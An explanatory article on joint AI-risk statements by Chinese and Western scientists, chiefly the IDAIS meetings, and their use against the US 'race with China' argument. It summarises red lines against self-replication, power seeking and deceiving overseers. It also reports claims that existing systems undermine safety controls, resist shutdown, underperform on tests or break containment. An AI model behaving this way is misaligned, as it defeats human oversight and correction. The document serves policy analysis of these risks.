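# Chinese scientists' warnings about AI catastrophe and their use in Western debate

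## The claim that China will not take AI catastrophe seriously, and why a Chinese warning bears on it

Since 2023, some of China's most senior computer scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The best known is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In the United States, people who want to slow or regulate AI cite these warnings against the race argument that the United States should not restrain AI development because China will not restrain its own. A dispute about American policy therefore depends partly on what a small group of Chinese academics believe and whether their beliefs reveal anything about the Chinese government.

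A few terms recur in the statements and in the dispute over them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own behavior. A red line is a capability or behavior that the signers think no AI system should ever have or show. A common example is the ability to copy itself without human help. Several of the statements came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that end in a signed text. Diplomats call such meetings unofficial dialogues, or Track 2 diplomacy. The participants are experts who do not formally represent their governments, so they can talk more freely but cannot commit anyone to anything.

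### The race argument and its premises

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, replied the same day in Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense*. He said that unless the Chinese Communist Party was "prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing", a pause could put the United States six months to a year behind. Republicans did not yet share a position on this. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, told the same outlet that he was "inclined to agree" with the technologists who urged caution. A few weeks later Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential candidate, gave Fox News a stronger version of Rounds's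 argument. He granted that AI was dangerous but said that a pause by American companies alone would make the danger worse, because China would carry on.

The reasoning has changed little since. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety because, he argued, the winner's values "will dominate AI". On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days earlier that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. A week later House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium for the same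 reason as Bessent, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported his remark in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

Opponents of regulation have also used the argument against measures far milder than a pause. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024, a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians in both parties make the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, saying "we want to win against China" at the same hearing where Cruz said much the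 same. A six-month halt in training and a testing requirement would cause very different delays, but people who make the argument seldom say how much a given rule would shorten the American lead.

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. China does not fear catastrophic risk from AI.
2. So China will not hold back its own development.
3. So American restraint only hands China the lead.

Rejecting restraint because China will not take AI catastrophe seriously also requires judging that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever restraint might prevent. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Transformer, makes that judgment openly: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Some people who worry about AI make a similar judgment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei,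 both tie a more democratic world to democracies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, before authoritarian states do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), however, argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end with no national winner if people lose control of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. They also doubt that the race is mutual, since China does not yet appear to them determined to reach superintelligence first.

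Politicians rarely say outright that China is unconcerned about AI catastrophe. Rounds, Bessent and Johnson predict what China will do without discussing its motives. The blunt version of the claim comes mostly from people who want to refute it. Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI opens *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* with the line "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" His colleague Kwan Yee Ng recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that after ChatGPT's release "some influential voices" described China as uncaring or unlikely to act. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz calls this argument "but China" and reckons that it ends about half of American debates over AI policy.

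There is some testimony that the claim critics dispute does circulate, including among people who build AI systems. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, from October 2025, Labenz describes policy discussions at a Berkeley conference whose participants included technical staff from leading AI developers. Many of these discussions assumed that China "will never slow down", and some that China "doesn't care about AI safety". This evidence is second-hand and does not show how many people hold the view.

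People can predict that China will not hold back without claiming that it is indifferent to the danger. Two rival governments may each prefer that both slow down, yet still race because each expects the other to. They may also doubt that a pause could be verified. At a Senate hearing in April 2023, which Gizmodo Australia covered, Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, thought it "very difficult" to broker a pause that anyone could verify. A warning from Chinese scientists resolves neither problem, but it is some evidence against indifference. That matters because a government with no fear of the technology would have no safety reason to want a deal.

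Chinese fear of AI catastrophe is close to a precondition for the United States and China to pause together. It does little to support the United States pausing alone, because a frightened rival may still take advantage of the pause. People often confuse the two proposals. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter keeps describing a joint pause with monitoring on both sides, and the opponent keeps replying that "our enemies won't pause".

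### Why the same warning may weigh more from a Chinese scientist

A counter-stereotypical messenger is a speaker whose message is the opposite of what the audience expects from someone in that group. People generally expect speakers to argue for their own interests, and Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) summarize research showing that when a speaker does otherwise, listeners judge the speaker more trustworthy and the message more valid. An American official learns little from a Western campaigner's warning of catastrophe, because campaigners are expected to give such warnings. In the race argument, China is the reckless rival, so a leading Chinese computer scientist would be expected to be enthusiastic or silent. A warning from such a person therefore needs another explanation, and sincere worry is an obvious one. The warning is also evidence of what people in China think, which the race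 argument makes assumptions about and which no Western warning could show, however eminent the signer.

Studies of American voters give the idea some support. Berinsky (2017) studied the rumor that Barack Obama's health-care law would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. Citizens across the political spectrum found Republicans credible when they denied the rumor against their party's interest, while a correction from a Democratic source lowered overall support for the law.

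Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, ran two experiments four days before the 2024 presidential election. Participants gave their estimate of Donald Trump's chances, read an expert's forecast as either The New York Times or Fox News had reported it, and gave a second estimate. The forecast favored Trump in one experiment and his opponent, Kamala Harris, in the other. To measure how strongly each reader took the forecast as evidence, the researchers used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. They inferred it from the two estimates:

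likelihood ratio = odds after reading ÷ odds before reading

A reader who moves from 50% to 60% has raised their odds from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5. A reader who moves from 80% to 90% has raised them from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, and so has treated the forecast as stronger evidence, although both moved ten points. The largest shifts came from Republicans who read the pro-Trump forecast in The New York Times and from Democrats who read the anti-Trump forecast in Fox News. The researchers conclude that surprise moved beliefs more than the credibility of the source did.

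This evidence applies less directly to Chinese scientists than it appears to. In both of the strongest cases, a distrusted outlet gave readers news that favored their own side. An American who already worries about AI and hears a Chinese scientist agree is in much the same position. For an American who holds the race argument, however, the message is unwelcome and the speaker comes from the rival camp, and no partisan in the experiments received a surprising message of that kind. Berinsky's Republicans do not fill this gap, because they were allies of the people most inclined to believe the rumor. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* also describes "source derogation", a well-documented way of dismissing an unwelcome message in which listeners attack the speaker's honesty or expertise instead of the argument, sometimes by invoking a negative stereotype of the speaker's group.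 Someone who thinks of China as cunning as well as reckless can read the warning as a trick to slow America down.

### Scientists who fear, a state that fears, a state that accepts limits

Both sides of the debate slide between three claims:

- Some eminent Chinese scientists fear an AI catastrophe.
- The Chinese state fears one.
- The Chinese state would accept limits on its AI development.

A signed statement bears directly only on the claim about scientists, and even there it shows only the views of the people who signed. The LessWrong forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* cautions that a sentence in a paper from a top university does not mean "the intelligentsia is taking this seriously". The race argument holds only if the claim about limits is false. Inferring that claim from a signature takes further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

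In October 2023 Yao and several other Chinese academics co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) asked Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about the paper. Drexel said that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so he would not have been surprised if the signers had cleared it with officials first. Such clearance might mean that officials shared the worry, but it might equally mean that Beijing saw some benefit in the safety discussion, such as time to work on its own AI. Anyone who takes the signatures as a sign of official fear is therefore guessing both that officials cleared the paper and that they did so out of worry.

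Leaders' own statements are better evidence of what the state fears, but they are harder to interpret. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that called for faster progress on "safeguards against loss of control", in the translation Labenz read on his podcast. Labenz considers the cynical reading, that "loss of control" means the Party's loss of control over society, incomplete but not wrong. The most common word in Chinese documents on the subject, anquan (安全), is also ambiguous. It means both "safety" and "security", as Huey-Meei Chang pointed out in a statement to the US Senate, and in official use it extends to political security, the protection of Party rule. An official who promises AI anquan may mean protection from runaway systems, foreign hackers, or chatbots that discuss forbidden topics. China Media Project's *How China Sees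 AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs from Western ones "in fundamental ways", and how far Chinese standards address catastrophic risk is disputed.

A state can fear a technology and still build it as fast as possible. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained entangled with geopolitical competition and technological progress. Beijing has since agreed to only modest measures with Washington. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Neither measure restricts what anyone may build. However, this is weak evidence that China would refuse restrictions, because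 Washington was not pressing for them. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown that same month is hard to interpret for a similar reason. China's commerce ministry attacked his essay, but *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also used it to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. A government could reject that package and still accept a limit that bound both countries equally, but no one had proposed such a limit to Beijing.

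China might also accept AI talks or safety rules without fearing catastrophe. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to ifeng's Chinese account of the speech, *美财长大放厥词* (2026), he added that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. Drexel had raised the possibility in 2023 that Chinese leaders would push for strict international safety rules to hold America back if they decided that export controls made it impossible to keep pace.

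## What the joint statements say and who signed them

Each of the five IDAIS meetings has ended in a statement. Four people convened the first, in October 2023: Andrew Yao; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that began as a project of the research group FAR.AI, has been the main organizer since the second meeting. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

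| Statement | Meeting | Hosts | Signers | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | 24 | 13 |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 |
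| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | at least 4 | at least 2 |

The Oxford count comes from the list in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's center at Berkeley. The next three counts come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Tsinghua IIIS, the institute Yao heads, lists Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signers. People working in China were about a fifth of the signers in Oxford and nearly half in Shanghai, and were a majority only in Beijing.

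### Oxford: a warning of existential risk and a shutdown rule

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended and some of them signed the statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute. The organizers released it on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit.

The signers wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control, and a nearer-term risk that terrorists would use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. CHAI printed the English and Chinese versions together, and the Chinese is slightly stronger, so the signers did not soften their warning for Chinese readers. The Chinese version uses 将 ("will") where the English says AI "may" pose an existential risk,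 and 必须 ("must") where the English says developers "should" satisfy regulators before deploying their most advanced systems.

The signers wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would also monitor large data centers, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. Developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies would give at least the same share of their funding to academic and nonprofit safety research. The most drastic proposal was the "immediate termination" of any system that crossed certain red lines, along with all its copies, but the signers did not specify where those lines should be.

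### Beijing: the five red lines

Five months later the second meeting supplied them. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, joined the group in Beijing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and compared the task with the cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. They then proposed five limits, as a list to which later meetings would add:

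- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities.
- Power seeking: no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Help with weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons.
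- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, even if the system never uses them. A developer would have to show that its system cannot do these things, which is much harder than showing that it has not done them. The line on power seeking applies only to what a system does. The other lines depend on the one on deception, because a test for other dangers is worth little if the system can fool the testers.

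None of the lines came with a measurement. They depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", which a government and a company could read very differently. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) examines the line on self-improvement and finds that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. For example, if an engineer starts an automated research program in the morning, one could argue either way about whether the engineer has approved the improvements it makes by evening. The signers knew that the lines were unfinished and asked for methods to make them testable before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them.

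For enforcement, they wanted governments to immediately register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, so that each government knows what is being built within its borders and can stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators should adopt matching requirements, and a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the shared standard. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who could meet it with rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signers also repeated the Oxford demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

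These measures depend on international agreement to different degrees. Any government could start a register now without waiting for a rival. The market rule works only if enough large economies join, because it relies on the threat of losing customers to keep countries from breaking the standard.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. Lee is not among the signers. FAR.AI, one of the event's organizers, says in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name or quote them.

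### Venice: how states might enforce the lines

The third meeting covered how states could prepare for dangerous systems and check one another's promises. It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. The signers asked states to cooperate on safety as an area "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over what AI can do, and they made three proposals.

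To prepare for emergencies, each state would first set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents and drawing up contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, which are warning signs fixed in advance that trigger a response. Later, the body could set standards for checking that states applied the rules, with market access as the reward.

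Under the safety assurance framework, regulators would set early-warning thresholds short of the red lines. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, which the signers define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write these. States could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks could shut down a model running in conditions it was not designed for.

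The last proposal was to create global funds for independent research on safety and verification. Verification methods would let a state check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets, and eventually let states check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signers mention outside audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. This only partly answers Jason Matheny's doubt about verifying a pause, because the signers were asking for money to develop such methods.

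Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduced the recommendations for Noema, a magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting, but the wording differs from the official text. In Gardels's version, the funds should eventually equal a third of AI research and development, as in the Oxford and Beijing statements. The official text says "a significant fraction". Gardels's version also requires a safety case only to show transparently that the probability of harm is low, while the official text requires the quantitative analysis. Gardels may have been working from an earlier draft, in which case the signers ended up asking for less money but stricter proof.

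The signers went further than the three proposals in one sentence, writing that in the longer term states should build an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". That would mean stopping such models before anyone trains them. Three of the best-known Chinese participants, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined the discussions remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

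### Shanghai: deception in existing systems

The fourth meeting was held days before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and focused on deception. The signers wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this as the main change from earlier statements, which had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, signed the statement, so the organization is not a neutral observer.

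The signers wanted developers to test their models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. They also wanted research into systems that are safe by design. They again called for red lines, this time as limits on behavior that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Limits on behavior are easier to check than the Beijing limits on ability, but they give less protection, because a system could comply for years while being able to break them.

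The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second meeting, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the fourth. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes both as state-backed, so the authorities evidently tolerated the meetings and funded institutions that helped to run them. Two of the Shanghai signers, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that evaluates AI systems and advises on policy. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the list of signers, although two of the laboratory's researchers are.

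### London: cyberattacks and biological misuse

The fifth group met at the Royal Society in April 2026, and Tsinghua AIR published the statement in Chinese and English in late May, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement covers what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals could do with AI. The signers expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states "within the next year", which would threaten hospitals, power grids and financial markets. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that frontier systems already outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and by mid-2025 could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

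The remedies are more concrete than those in the earlier texts. On cyberattacks, the signers asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Trusted defenders would get early access to the most capable models so they could repair weaknesses first. On biology, the signers wanted governments to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This last measure would heavily affect Chinese companies, because they release many of the best open-weight models.

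The signers said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. This request is narrower than a joint limit on development, and probably easier, because neither government has to trust the other's intentions to want terrorists kept away from these tools. The statement mentions loss of control, the main subject of the Shanghai text, only in its closing lines, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". It does not use the word "existential" or the phrase "red line".

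The second omission is striking because the London signers were describing systems that were close to crossing two of the Beijing lines, or had already crossed them. They wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out attacks that once required weeks of specialist labor, and that controlled studies showed AI giving substantial help with virology protocols. In 2023 the Oxford signers had wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, whereas the London signers asked for access controls, monitoring and delayed releases. They may have concluded that a shutdown was no longer a realistic request, or that these systems had not yet crossed the lines. Nobody can settle which explanation is right, because the lines included no measurements.

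The English and Chinese texts also give different figures for the stakes. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference has no obvious political purpose and looks like an error.

### The main Chinese signers

Yao is the only person working in China who signed all five statements, except perhaps Zhang Ya-Qin. According to Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao was born in Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967 and won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. He returned in 2004 to join Tsinghua, where he now heads two faculties, and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He did not make his name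 by building large AI models, but his worry about AI draws on his own field. He told Jin that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, comes without theoretical guarantees.

Zhang Ya-Qin, who spent years at Baidu, is closer to industry. He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He signed in Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai and London. The records conflict on whether he signed in Venice. His name is missing from the list IDAIS published, but he was at the meeting, and FAR.AI's page lists him and Dawn Song of Berkeley as signers. If both signed, the Venice total rises to 33, with 12 working in China.

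Zeng Yi directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and founded a center devoted to AI's long-term risks. He signed the first three statements but not the Shanghai one. He does not appear to have changed his mind, since he publicly backed a separate international appeal for AI red lines in September 2025.

Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and directs the university's institute for international AI governance. Fu Ying, who signed the same three statements, is a former vice foreign minister. Their signatures are some evidence that the concern has spread among people with experience of government, but they add little technical authority. Some signers, including Xue and Zeng, hold or have held official advisory posts.

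Few people from companies signed. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, signed the red lines in Beijing but neither of the next two statements. He is the only head of a Chinese large-model developer on the first four lists. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and nobody from the company signed in Shanghai. The only signer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was its head of research, Li Hang, who signed in Beijing. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Tian Tian, who runs the smaller company RealAI, signed in both Beijing and Shanghai.

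Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements. These companies build many of China's strongest models, so the lists are limited evidence of what the people who would have to observe a red line think. Their absence doesn't prove indifference, since they may not have been invited, and an executive can take safety seriously without signing anything. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, wrote in 2026 that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Western companies are hardly better represented. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four statements.

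### Other joint texts, and how much a signature commits the signer to

Chinese and Western scientists signed three further texts. The earliest is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposes no measures, so company heads could sign it and continue developing AI.

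*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* appeared in the journal Science in May 2024, after an earlier version in October 2023. Its 25 authors included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist who later signed in Shanghai. They argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Like the Oxford signers, they wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Co-authoring a scientific paper is a somewhat stronger sign of engagement than adding a name to a list, because co-authors take responsibility for the argument as well as the conclusion.

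The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence has the strongest wording. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it.

Research agendas are at the other end. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), for example, lists the scientific problems its contributors consider most urgent. Anyone who endorses such a list agrees that certain questions deserve study and funding. A researcher who wants China to reach superintelligence first could endorse it, since a country racing ahead also needs its systems to work as intended, but could not consistently sign the prohibition.

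The IDAIS statements fall between these extremes. The Oxford and Venice statements would mostly let development continue under supervision, and a developer that proved its case could proceed. The Beijing statement ruled out certain abilities altogether. Nobody had built a superintelligent system when the scientists signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so that call would have taken no existing product off the market, though it sounds stricter than the Beijing statement. The Beijing line on cyberattacks could take existing products off the market, and a Chinese company head who signed it was accepting a limit that might soon apply to the company's own models.

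None of these texts calls for one country to stop while others continue. A government could adopt some of the measures alone, such as registering models, with little harm to its position. The more demanding ones depend on shared standards, coordinated regulators or an international body. The Chinese signers have therefore endorsed joint limits and domestic supervision, but have not said that China should hold back if the United States does not.

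## The case that the statements refute the race argument

People who use the Chinese warnings to rebut the race argument say it wrongly assumes that China is indifferent to catastrophe. Yao, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin have publicly warned of catastrophe, in Beijing as well as Oxford. On this view, two countries that fear the same disaster have a reason to prevent it together.

A simple calculation shows why even a little fear could matter. Suppose the United States has agreed to hold back and China must decide whether to do the same. Racing on alone would win China a lead worth G. It would also raise the probability of a catastrophe by p, and the catastrophe would cost China H. China does better to hold back when

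p × H > G

An indifferent government acts as though p were zero, so it always races and no agreement can last. Once p is above zero, the decision depends mostly on the size of H. If Beijing thought a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the lead would be good, it should hold back as soon as racing added more than one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. China's leaders would only have to think that Zeng might be right, even if they did not share his alarm.

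However, the calculation should use the value of p that China's leaders believe, not the signers' value, and it assumes that China can tell whether the United States is holding back.

The warnings might therefore support a modest conclusion, that Chinese indifference is a myth, or a more ambitious one, that China would agree to limits. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, gives the race argument as people in AI circles often put it: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Chinese indifference is not part of this version, so answering it requires the ambitious conclusion. Brian Tse, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Nathan Labenz all argue for the modest conclusion, and each goes beyond it to a different extent.

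### Brian Tse's essay in TIME

Tse's essay came out on 13 August 2025, about three weeks after the Shanghai meeting whose statement he signed. In the opening, which Concordia AI's *Op-Ed* reprints, he calls the race argument "flawed logic" that serves as an excuse for "a reckless race to the bottom". He names no scientist there and cites none of the joint statements. Nearly all his evidence comes from the government. In April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented" risks, and the national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse also mentions new technical standards and the removal of noncompliant products from the market, and says the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled within a year.

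Tse gives most prominence to a remark that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made at Davos in January 2025. Ding compared safety to brakes, without which a driver "can't step on the accelerator with confidence". Tse infers that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite for progress. If he is right, they are not indifferent to safety. But Ding's point was that brakes let a driver go faster, so his remark gives reason to expect Chinese safety rules and, if anything, to doubt that China will slow down.

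Tse's proposals in the essay require little more than the modest conclusion. He points to threats that experts and government bodies in both countries recognize, including biological misuse and loss of control. He asks for renewed official talks, which had last taken place in May 2024, technical work to build trust, and a coordinated response to incidents. A government could agree to all of this without delaying any model. That October, on The Cognitive Revolution, Tse came closer to the ambitious conclusion when he and Labenz discussed shared red lines as one path to cooperation. Shared red lines are limits, and nothing in the opening of the essay shows that Beijing would accept any.

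Tse has a stake in being believed, because Concordia AI gains standing if foreigners take Chinese safety work seriously. Concordia does its safety work in Beijing, wrote a risk-management framework for frontier AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and needs to stay on good terms with the authorities. But it does publish unflattering results. In its public monitor of 47 models, which Labenz describes, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, score lower on safety relative to their capability than closed models, most of them American.

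### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Such a halt would need China's participation, so MIRI has a direct interest in showing that China might join. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), released in April and revised in July and October, is a short memo of quotations for American policymakers.

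Eight of the thirteen entries in the October version quote Chinese leaders and state bodies or describe agreements that China's government joined. Some of the officials quoted describe loss of control much as the scientists do. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people need "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

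In September 2026 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity and AI safety standards, described a trend toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems make themselves more capable. It urged vigilance about whether the trend's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control". The committee listed deception and disobedience among the risks and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on tests or broke out of containment. This is the best evidence in the memo against the idea that China is indifferent to AI risk, because none of these dangers has much to do with censorship.

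Other official statements are weaker evidence that Beijing fears an AI catastrophe. Premier Li Qiang called in 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", and the foreign ministry has supported an international institution to govern AI. A government that wanted influence over the world's rules would ask for both, whether or not it feared a catastrophe. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards.

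When MIRI turns to the scientists, it relies mainly on what individuals have said:

- Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks.
- Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In a 2024 interview Zeng said that superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants.
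- Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua security scholar, called in 2025 for the two countries to rebuild trust so they could "address the existential risks of AI".

MIRI does not cite an IDAIS statement in any of the three versions. The only joint appeals by scientists in the memo are two that American nonprofits published and Zeng signed: the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction and the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Senator Rounds responded to the letter by demanding evidence that the Communist Party would pause too. Zeng, who signed it, is a scientist at a Chinese state academy but cannot commit the Party to anything.

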